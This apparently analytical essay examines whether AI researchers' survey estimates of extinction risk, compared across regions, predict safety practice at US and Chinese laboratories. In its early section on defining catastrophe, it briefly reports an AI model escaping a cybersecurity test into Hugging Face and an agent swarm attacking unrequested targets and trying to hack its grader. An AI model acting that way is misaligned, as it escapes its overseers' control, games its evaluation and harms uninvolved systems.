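# AI Researchers' Beliefs about Catastrophic Risk and Laboratory Safety Practice across Countries

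## The question and the terms needed to answer it

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The median was 5% for both North America and Europe. Yet the research firm SemiAnalysis could match a published safety test result to only 3.6% of the models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

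These findings conflict only if fear makes people careful, and many people assume that it does. The claim to test is that laboratories take more care where researchers give catastrophe a higher probability.

The claim is plausible. A researcher who expects disaster can move into safety work, argue for delaying a release, or resign. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes pressure of this kind at the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI, where employees reportedly worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. But a company's safety practice may not reflect researchers' beliefs. Many survey respondents do not work at the companies building the most capable models, and those who do may have no say over release dates. A company may also test its models thoroughly because a regulator requires it, even if nobody on its staff expects a catastrophe.

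### Catastrophe, frontier laboratories and safety practice

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. An incident from the summer of 2026 fell short of this because nobody was hurt. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) recounts how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even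 that would fall short of the definition if people could eventually clean up the machines, but a swarm that nobody could ever remove from the systems people depend on would meet it.

Grace and colleagues asked about a narrower set of outcomes than catastrophic risk. Their question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which excludes, for instance, an engineered virus that kills hundreds of millions of people but leaves the rest alive. Everyday worry about AI is much broader. In the same survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, which a person can believe while putting the chance of extinction at zero.

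A frontier laboratory is an organisation that builds AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Anthropic is a clear example because its Claude Opus 5.5 came first, with 58 points, in the ranking that the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published in late October.

Safety practice is what a laboratory does to find and reduce dangers, including research, testing, staffing, security, disclosure and limits on release. For example, Thorbecke reports that in late 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek had an outside group examine the risk of people losing control of its V4 Pro model. A published promise to do such a thing is only a safety commitment. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. That pledge becomes practice once the evaluators are inside the company and can see what they need.

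Outsiders tend to judge safety practice as a whole by disclosure, because it is the easiest part to see. This can mislead them, since the Chinese companies with no published results could have run tests privately, as China Economic Review points out, and somebody else may also test their models. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. However, most of the results it has reported across its tests are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so readers learn that some Chinese models carry high risks but often not which companies made them.

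People also disagree about which practices are careful. Chinese developers often release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and users can remove the safeguards. Leading American companies keep their most powerful models closed. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, it first tried commercial American models, but their safety restrictions prevented them from analysing some of the malicious code. Hall reports that the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. This case is evidence against treating open release as simply careless.

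### Whose beliefs

Remarks such as "the Chinese take AI risk seriously" tend to conflate working researchers, laboratory leaders, officials and the public.

The claim concerns working researchers. The 2,778 respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey had all published in at least one of six leading AI venues in the previous year, and they included both academics and people in industry. A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the experts least familiar with basic AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A country's average level of concern may therefore partly reflect how many of its researchers know those ideas.

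Laboratory leaders have more direct power over practice, since they set budgets and release dates. Some of them express strong concern. Amodei wants the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), has said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, will require international cooperation to keep every country safe. But leaders speak to investors, regulators and job applicants at the same time, so their stated beliefs may differ from their private opinions more than researchers' questionnaire answers do.

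Officials face yet another set of pressures. In September 2026 US President Donald Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who bring up scenarios that will not happen, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). The same month, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering", but Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) shows that he was answering a question about Amodei's view that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States. Beijing's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, also from September, lists loss of control among the risks. Treating Guo's remark as the Chinese view of catastrophic AI risk would therefore misrepresent even the Chinese government's view, let alone that of Chinese researchers.

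The public's views are also a poor guide to researchers' views, and researchers tend to agree. More than half of those surveyed by Grace and colleagues attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median estimate of around 50% for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among the surveyed researchers. People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk do not represent the American public, and the event took place more than two years after the researcher survey. Still, this tenfold gap is much larger than the twofold regional gap that prompted the question.

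### Where the frontier laboratories are

Only two countries have frontier laboratories in any number. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, calls China the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories trying to reach the frontier. Anthropic has an interest in how people see that race, but the autumn rankings are consistent with its claim. In late October Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in the Artificial Analysis index, with Google next, while three Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, made the leading open-weight models. By early November Google had moved into first place, one point ahead of Anthropic (Souissi, 2026, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*). The order changes within weeks, but the group of companies at the top changes much less.

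| Country or region | Leaders in the autumn 2026 rankings | Other main developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | xAI, Meta |
| China | Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax, StepFun |
| Europe | None | Mistral (France) |

Google is a little hard to place in the table because its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. Otherwise, the comparison includes Europe mostly for its researchers and laws.

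Whether the Chinese companies belong on the list depends on how "near" is defined. Moonshot's best model scored 46 in October, 12 points behind the leader. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026, while Stanford's AI Index found that Chinese models had largely erased it. Under a strict standard, China has no frontier laboratory and there is nothing to compare. Most writers on the subject use a looser standard that includes some or all of the nine.

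The list was shorter not long ago, when Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company, DeepSeek, could make frontier or near-frontier models. It may soon be longer. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three big Chinese firms from other parts of the technology industry have started to develop their own models. For now, even a generous count gives about fourteen companies in two countries, which is very little data for a general law about belief and behaviour.

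### What "predict" could mean

The claim that researchers' beliefs predict laboratories' safety practice could be about differences between countries, between laboratories within a country, or over time, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

The country-level claim is that the country with the more worried researchers will have the more careful laboratories. People usually have this version in mind, and it is the hardest to test. With only two countries to compare, the more worried one would also be the more careful one half the time by chance. Averages for a country's researchers also may not describe the people at any one of its companies, a problem known as the ecological fallacy.

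Comparing laboratories inside one country avoids some of this difficulty, because they share a government, national laws and much of a labour market. They still differ a great deal. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a substantial gap between its three highest-rated companies and a next tier of xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Meta and xAI are American, so the average belief of American researchers cannot explain why they differ from the leading American laboratories, since that average is the same for all of them. The beliefs of each company's own staff or founders might explain it, but finding out would require surveying each laboratory separately.

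The claim about time is that labs tighten their safety practice after researchers' belief in catastrophic risk rises. Several Chinese companies stepped up their safety work in the autumn of 2026. Tencent, for example, published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. This change may not have resulted from growing alarm among Chinese researchers, because Chinese officials had recently announced plans for AI legislation and the Hugging Face break-in had given everyone a new reason to worry. An event like the break-in can both alarm researchers and lead companies to take more care, even if neither effect causes the other.

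Researchers' beliefs might predict laboratory practice quite well only because law or competition shapes both. In that case, beliefs would still be useful for forecasting practice, but persuading researchers to change them might not make laboratories safer.

### Why rivals argue about each other's carefulness

Beliefs about how careful the other side is already influence arguments over AI policy. In May 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that growing numbers of researchers in China's laboratories and policy community are concerned about AI safety, but said this trend had not produced safety practices on par with those in American laboratories. It added that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models faster and with less care. For these reasons, and because it feared authoritarian power, it concluded that the United States and its allies should tighten export controls on chips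 and curb distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's model) to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the companies it was describing and would gain from the restrictions. Its description of Chinese practice also quickly became outdated, given what Tencent, DeepSeek and others did that autumn.

By contrast, after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese newspaper Global Times, owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, argued that a company that truly believed in slowing down would act accordingly. It pointed to Anthropic's plans for a record stock market listing and its enormous purchases of computing power, and to OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra that month. It concluded that the talk of safety served to protect market dominance.

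The Global Times argument works only if the claim about belief and practice is true, because otherwise a company's lack of caution would not show that it lacks the belief. Anthropic's argument depends on the claim being false, at least in China, where by its account researchers have become more worried but not more cautious. Neither argument settles whether the claim is true. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training, and most of his plan depended on companies and governments acting together. A company can sincerely fear a race and still compete in it, because stopping alone would let a competitor take the lead. Anthropic's spending is therefore what one would expect whether or not its fear is sincere.

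American officials argue more bluntly from what a rival would do. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its edge over China, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. That objection to a pause weakens if Chinese laboratories would slow down too, but researchers' fears are a good reason to expect that they might only if belief predicts practice. Whether it does also matters for a treaty. The last step of Amodei's plan is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments that takes into account how hard it is to verify compliance. If belief reliably predicted practice, negotiators could learn a good deal from a cheap survey of the other side's researchers. If it does not, they will need inspectors in the laboratories even when the researchers there say they are frightened.

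## What surveys of AI researchers show by country

Three large surveys of people who publish AI research allow some comparison between countries. The 10% and 5% figures come from the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which Grace and colleagues published in its final form in October 2025. An older survey, which Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) describe in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gives separate results for people who studied in China. The largest comes from a team at University College London (UCL), whose results O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

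| | Grace and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2023 | September–October 2019 | June–July 2024 |
| Who received it | Authors at six leading AI venues in 2022 | Authors at two leading AI conferences, in 2018 or 2015 | Authors of AI preprints since 2020 |
| Respondents | 2,778 | 524 | 4,260 |
| Response rate | 15% | 17% | 7.6% |
| Reward | $50 or equivalent | One-in-ten chance of $250 | None |
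| Geographical measure | Region of first degree | Country and region of first degree; place of work | Country of work |

None of these teams set out to reach the staff of frontier laboratories. About 80% of respondents to the 2019 survey worked in academia, and 77% of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. In the AI Impacts survey, the share of people from industry was 61% as large among sampled respondents as among sampled non-respondents. Their underrepresentation may not have changed the headline result much, because the median answer on extinction was 5% in both academia and industry. But "industry" covers far more companies than the fourteen or so that might count as frontier laboratories.

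### The extinction question

Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey answered one of three versions of the extinction question, assigned at random. In the general version, 1,321 people estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another 661 estimated the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome, and 655 answered the general question for the next 100 years only.

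Grace and colleagues do not say which version or versions produced the regional medians of 10% and 5%, how many people from each region answered, or whether the difference was statistically significant. The figures are unchanged from their January 2024 preprint.

When one group's median is twice another's, the difference in worry could be much smaller than that. People tend to answer questions like this with round numbers, so a group's median can jump from 5% to 10% once half of its members answer 10% or more. On the general version of the survey's question, 47% of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and the median was 5%. On the version about loss of control, 51% did, and the median was 10%.

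The regional gap could be nearly as slight, or it could be very large, because the published medians are consistent with both. Of the people who gave both a region and a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, about 39% had first degrees from Asia. Suppose this group made up the same proportion of those who answered the extinction question. If 51% of the group and 44% of everyone else put the chance at 10% or more, the overall share would be about 47% and the medians could match the published ones exactly. They could also match if the shares were 70% and 32%.

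Sampling error also matters next to a four-point margin. If the regional medians come from the general version alone, roughly 500 Asian graduates answered it, and sampling error in a group of that size typically moves a percentage by about two points. The team's anonymised data are public, and the share of respondents in each region who answered 10% or more would be a better guide than the medians.

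Grace and colleagues do not emphasize the gap. They write that region affected answers "somewhat", and they cite the similarity of answers across regions as evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. Quoting the 10% and 5% as proof of an East–West divide goes beyond what they concluded.

### A second question without the gap

Almost everyone in the survey also answered a broader question about the long run. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five possible effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

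| Median probability | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The paper groups respondents by the region where they earned their first degree and gives no separate figures for Europe. On this question, those with first degrees from Asia seem more hopeful than the others and no more afraid. They gave more weight to both kinds of good outcome and less to moderately bad ones.

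The median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment is hard to reconcile with the median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome. The question about an "extremely bad" outcome assumed that HLMI exists, which should raise the risk, if anything. Some respondents may have thought that weaker AI could cause extinction, or that permanent disempowerment would not be extremely bad. The format may also have mattered, because people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes may give each one less than if they were asked for a single number. Among all respondents, 38% gave the "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 10%, compared with 41% to 51% on the three extinction questions.

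That difference helps explain how a regional gap could appear in one set of medians but not the other. On the extinction questions, close to half of all respondents answered 10% or more, so Asian graduates would need to be only modestly more worried for their median to rise. On the broader question, only 38% answered 10% or more. The share among Asian graduates could have been several points higher, perhaps even close to half, without moving their median off 5%. Both results are therefore compatible with a moderate regional difference in worry, and also with almost none.

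Another reason for caution about differences of a few percentage points is that the median answer can vary that much between surveys without any change of region. Grace and colleagues report that in a separate part of the 2019 survey, the median for "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. All four surveys drew on authors at leading AI conferences.

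### Earlier dates for human-level AI

The regional difference in timing is better established than the one in extinction estimates. In 2023, respondents overall gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047. Those with first degrees from Asia put that date 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. The timing comparison covers 624 people with first degrees from Asia, 499 from Europe, 414 from North America and 72 from other regions, whereas no group sizes are given for the extinction medians.

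Grace and colleagues report that Asian graduates expected HLMI significantly sooner than North American graduates in all three AI Impacts surveys. The gap persisted even though the sample grew from 738 respondents at two conferences in 2022 to almost four times as many at six venues in 2023. The overall forecast also moved from 2060 to 2047 between those two surveys.

The direction of the regional gap is more reliable than its exact size of 11 years. Half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. The first method put the 50% date 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The team assigned the methods at random, so they are unlikely to have created the regional gap. But if phrasing can shift the answers by 17 years, the forecasts are probably not precise enough to measure an 11-year gap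 exactly.

Earlier timelines might also account for the odd combination of more extinction risk and more hope. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful soon has reason to think that it could do enormous good as well as enormous harm. Two other results fit this idea:

- AI Impacts respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median extinction risk of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. They also gave "extremely good" outcomes 15%, against 10%. This is almost the same profile as that of the Asian graduates.
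- In the UCL survey, 5% of researchers who considered artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Yet the believers in AGI were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

If the same thing is happening among Asian graduates, they worry more because they expect AI to be more capable than others do. The published results do not show whether this is so. It would matter a good deal for laboratories, because a researcher who gives catastrophe a 10% chance for this reason may also see more to gain from continuing to develop AI.

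### What "Asia" means in these surveys

AI Impacts grouped respondents by the region where they took their first degree. This is easy to record and reflects something about a person's background, but it doesn't show where they work now, and AI researchers move often.

In the 2019 survey, 39% of the respondents whose first degree Zhang and colleagues could trace from public information had taken it in Asia, but only 12% of all respondents worked there. Even if everyone working in Asia had studied there, little more than a third of those with Asian first degrees could have been working in Asia. North America had the opposite pattern, with 27% of the first degrees and 54% of the jobs. If the AI Impacts sample is at all similar, most of the respondents counted in Asia's 10% median live elsewhere, and some may well work for American frontier laboratories.

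A second difficulty is that the survey's Asian group combines China with other countries. In the part of the 2019 survey about AI safety, 42 of the 98 Asian graduates had studied in China. Zhang's team published averages and group sizes for both China and Asia, so readers can subtract the Chinese answers and estimate the average for the rest of Asia.

| Average answer, by place of first degree | China | Rest of Asia (estimate) | United States | Europe |
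|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the Chinese government (0–3) | 1.30 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Trust in Tencent (0–3) | 1.59 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Trust in Alibaba (0–3) | 1.31 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Importance of reducing risks from US–China competition (0–3) | 2.26 | 1.6 | 1.90 | 1.59 |
| Importance of preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties (0–3) | 2.10 | 2.6 | 2.50 | 2.81 |
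| Importance of safe, trustworthy and aligned AI (0–3) | 2.53 | 2.5 | 2.19 | 2.23 |
| Familiarity with AI safety research (0–4) | 1.98 | 2.3 | 2.48 | 2.12 |

The groups are small, with as few as 14 people in the Chinese column, so only large differences are informative. Graduates from the rest of Asia answered the trust questions almost exactly as Americans and Europeans did, while Chinese graduates answered very differently, so an average for "Asia" would describe neither group. The two Asian groups agree with each other and differ from the West only in the row about aligned AI.

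The AI Impacts regional figures don't show which of these patterns the extinction answers follow. The 10% median might reflect the answers of researchers from China, India, South Korea or all three, so calling it the Chinese figure would be a guess.

First degrees still have some use as a measure. When Zhang and colleagues looked at trust in all the organisations on their list together, people who had studied in China were more trusting than people who had studied in the United States, by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 3. The difference remained after the team accounted for where people worked. Place of work made almost no difference, although that estimate is imprecise because so few respondents worked in China. People seem to keep the attitudes they form early when they move. Undergraduate region may therefore be a fair measure of background but a poor measure of opinion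 inside a country's laboratories.

### Safety, companies and rivalry in the 2019 survey

Of the three surveys, the 2019 one comes closest to comparing China with the United States directly, though its governance section had no question about extinction. It defined AI safety research broadly, as work to make systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Respondents rated whether the field should have more or less priority than it had at the time, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more").

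About 68% of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority, and where they took their first degree made no significant difference. After adjusting for familiarity with the subject, gender and workplace, those with first degrees from the United States scored 0.09 higher than those with first degrees from Asia, and those with first degrees from Europe scored 0.13 higher than the Asian group. The margins of error were around 0.4, so the survey could have missed a modest gap but probably not one of half a point or more in either direction. Gender made a larger and significant difference, with men scoring 0.48 lower than women and people of other genders.

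American graduates were more familiar with the field than Chinese graduates, averaging 2.48 against 1.98 on a scale from 0 to 4. The gap is a little over twice its standard error (a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance). In the 2025 survey of 111 experts, people who were less familiar with the field tended to be less concerned. If the same pattern held between countries, Chinese graduates would be less worried than American graduates.

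The Chinese graduates were less familiar with the subject than the Americans, but they showed no sign of caring less about it on the two most relevant items. Respondents rated from 0 to 3 how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems over the next ten years. On making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, the Chinese graduates averaged 2.53 and the Americans 2.19. On preventing critical failures, such as a regional power cut lasting several days or a trillion-dollar market crash, they averaged 2.58 and 2.57 respectively. Each average is based on between 22 and 43 people, and neither item describes extinction.

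The two countries differed much more clearly in their trust in companies. Respondents said how far they would trust an organisation to act in the public's best interests if it were in a position to strongly shape advanced AI.

- American graduates gave the seven Western companies on the list an average of about 1.2 out of 3 and the three Chinese companies about 0.5.
- Chinese graduates gave the Western companies about 1.6 and the Chinese companies about 1.3.

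Chinese graduates trusted both groups of companies more than American graduates did, and the gap between their ratings of the two groups was significantly smaller. They still trusted the Western companies somewhat more. Their highest average ratings went to Microsoft (1.90) and OpenAI (1.81).

These answers about trust bear on safety practice more directly than estimates of extinction do, because a researcher who trusts the companies has less reason to demand outside checks on them, whatever probability they give to disaster. The answers are also old. The list included neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek, and OpenAI had only recently stopped being purely non-profit.

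Of the thirteen problems on the list, the 2019 respondents cared least about US–China competition, giving it an average score of 1.77. Chinese graduates gave it 2.26 and Americans 1.90, but with groups of 17 and 39 people, the difference was not statistically significant. Europeans gave it 1.59. Zhang and colleagues point out that the wording may have lowered the scores, because someone can take the rivalry seriously and still doubt that companies and governments would reduce the danger by managing it.

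Asian graduates also favored sharing trained models more strongly than North Americans or Europeans did. The survey asked how openly researchers should share parts of their work, on a scale from 0 to 5. For trained models, Asian graduates averaged 4.04, which corresponds to needing a very strong reason not to share. North Americans averaged 3.16 and Europeans 3.29, closer to the view that sharing should only be encouraged. The gap is nearly four times its standard error, which makes it one of the larger regional differences in the survey. The 18 Chinese graduates who answered averaged 3.67, so the average for the rest of Asia must have been above 4.04. A preference for open models may therefore have been common among Asian researchers well before Chinese companies became known for open-weight releases.

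Europeans differed from the other groups mainly on state power. They gave the most importance to preventing intrusive surveillance and most strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, averaging −1.46 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −1.24 for Americans and −0.89 for Chinese graduates. Chinese graduates leaned slightly in favour of work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, while the other two groups leaned against it. However, respondents were judging work for the country where they did research, so a Chinese graduate in California was judging work on American weapons and surveillance.

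### People who work in China

The 2019 survey reached very few researchers working in China, as distinct from graduates of Chinese universities. It asked only people who did research in the United States or China about those two countries' militaries. Only ten of the 126 answers came from people working in China, and Zhang and colleagues left those ten out of their main comparison.

The UCL survey covered China much better. Of the 3,765 respondents who named the country where they worked, 8% (about 300 people) worked in China, 25% in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 29% in the European Union. The team offered the survey only in English, which probably favoured Chinese researchers with stronger international ties.

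O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. They sorted 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk.

That low figure partly reflects how the team categorized answers. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, they come to about 10%, although some answers may appear in more than one category and not all of them describe a catastrophe. The result does not contradict the AI Impacts medians, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about something that seems nearly certain, such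 as false information.

The paper does not compare China with other countries. The only country it checked separately was the United Kingdom, where researchers did not differ markedly from the rest on any major issue. A comparison on existential risk would in any case have been rough, because only about ten researchers in China would have named it if they did so at the overall rate, and about twenty at twice that rate. A comparison on more popular answers, or on the multiple-choice questions, would be more reliable. About half of all respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, for example, so 300 respondents would be enough to show whether researchers in China share the early timelines that AI Impacts found among Asian graduates.

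### Which differences recur

Only one regional difference has appeared repeatedly. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who graduated in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than those who graduated in North America. These three results are not fully independent, because the same project asked very similar questions each time. They also describe Asia as a whole, not individual countries.

The higher extinction estimate comes from one question in one year. The strongest other evidence for it is that Asian graduates gave more importance to safe and aligned AI in 2019. However, the medians for "extremely bad" outcomes were identical, and support for safety research did not differ significantly. These results make it unlikely that Asian researchers are much less worried than Western ones, but they don't establish whether Asian researchers are more worried, and they provide very little evidence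 about China in particular.

The large gap in trust between Chinese and American graduates also comes from a single survey, now seven years old, but it does not depend on a median that a few answers could shift. European graduates matched North American graduates on extinction, and in 2019 they stood out instead for their concern about surveillance and weapons. Any attempt to explain differences in laboratory practice by differences in fear therefore relies on a weak measurement of that fear.

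## Whether survey answers measure what researchers believe

A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 5% may be reporting a long-held belief, guessing on the spot, reacting to the wording of the question, or giving an answer that seems safe. Most answers probably mix these, but tests can help separate them. A guess should shift more easily than a settled belief when the researcher hears counterarguments or the question is reworded. An answer given because it seems safe should change when the survey is anonymous.

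### Settled beliefs and quick guesses

People who specialise in catastrophic risk do seem to have settled views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction, discussed threats to humanity for four months. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views. The specialists' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

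Many researchers in the AI Impacts survey had thought little about the subject. Of roughly 2,700 respondents, about 1,100 told Grace and colleagues they had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, while another 600 or so had given it little or very little. The survey gave "I can't remember thinking about this" as an example of the lowest option. The median extinction estimate among these 600 was still 5%, which can hardly represent a settled belief.

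Other answers also look like guesses. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but in answers to a separate set of questions about every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. A gap of more than sixty years also appeared in 2016 and 2022, so a group's average can stay stable for years even when it depends heavily on how the question is framed.

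A person's probability estimate can also give a misleading impression of their attitude. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

### What a change of wording can do

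The AI Impacts team randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the extinction question, so any systematic difference between the groups' answers comes from the wording.

| Cause of extinction or severe disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
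| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. But respondents gave it a higher probability, perhaps because a named cause makes the outcome easier to picture. The effect is probably real, since the means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error, and the medians were also 5% and 10% in the smaller 2022 survey. It doubles the median, as does a first degree from Asia.

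Karger's team found a far larger effect in the general public. They first asked 912 American college graduates for percentages, and the median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. They then showed people from the same sample ten examples of known odds, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". Their median estimate was 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000.

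This design changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show which mattered more. The format can itself affect answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers of "1 in X" odds can mistake a larger X for a larger risk. The examples also seem to have acted as anchors. When Karger's team removed the lowest odds from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained, perhaps meaning only that the risk was very small.

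On the other hand, examples can make people's estimates more accurate. During the interview, the host first put the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, the host raised that estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

Grace answered the worry about tiny probabilities in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, arguing that a researcher who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is reasonable, but the college graduates' 2% was also too large to be a rounding error, and it still fell sharply. Grace also pointed out that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably come across other rare risks, give similar or higher numbers than the rest. This is better evidence, although worried people may be the ones who think about it most.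 Karger's team had not yet tried the experiment on experts at the time of the interview. Until somebody does, the 5% is good evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, but weak evidence about its size.

### Whether the questions presuppose the threat

Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich says many of the questions take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some tell respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it because the survey named no mechanism for extinction and did not specify what the AI would be able to do.

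O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) argue more broadly that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain they are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few people could have quit in protest. Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that policymakers have to rely on someone's guesses and that the survey disproves the old assumption that nobody in AI is worried.

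Dietterich is right that some questions assume the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, but there is no sign that this raised the estimates. Answers of 10% or more were less common on the question with that assumption than on the three extinction questions without it. It is harder to answer the objection that simply asking about extinction makes it seem like a real possibility. Low dropout shows that respondents were willing to answer, but not that they would have raised the subject themselves.

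### A main worry and a probability

When the UCL team asked respondents for one main worry, only 3.4% of answers were about existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam calls this result a corrective to media hype.

Honest answers from the same people could produce both that low figure and the AI Impacts median, even though the two seem to conflict. If every AI researcher gave extinction a 5% chance and worried most about misinformation, the AI Impacts median would be 5% and the UCL figure for existential risk would be zero.

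The open-ended question shows which worries researchers prioritize, but not how likely they think their lower-ranked worries are. Their priorities may be the better guide to what they choose to work on, while their probability estimates may matter more for whether they would support delaying a dangerous model. Researchers in one country could easily appear more worried than those elsewhere on one measure and less worried on the other.

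### Whether a question works the same way everywhere

A survey that compares countries needs measurement invariance, which means that people with the same belief tend to give the same answer whichever group they belong to. Leading wording creates a false gap between two countries if it pushes answers up in only one of them, but not if it pushes everyone's answers up equally.

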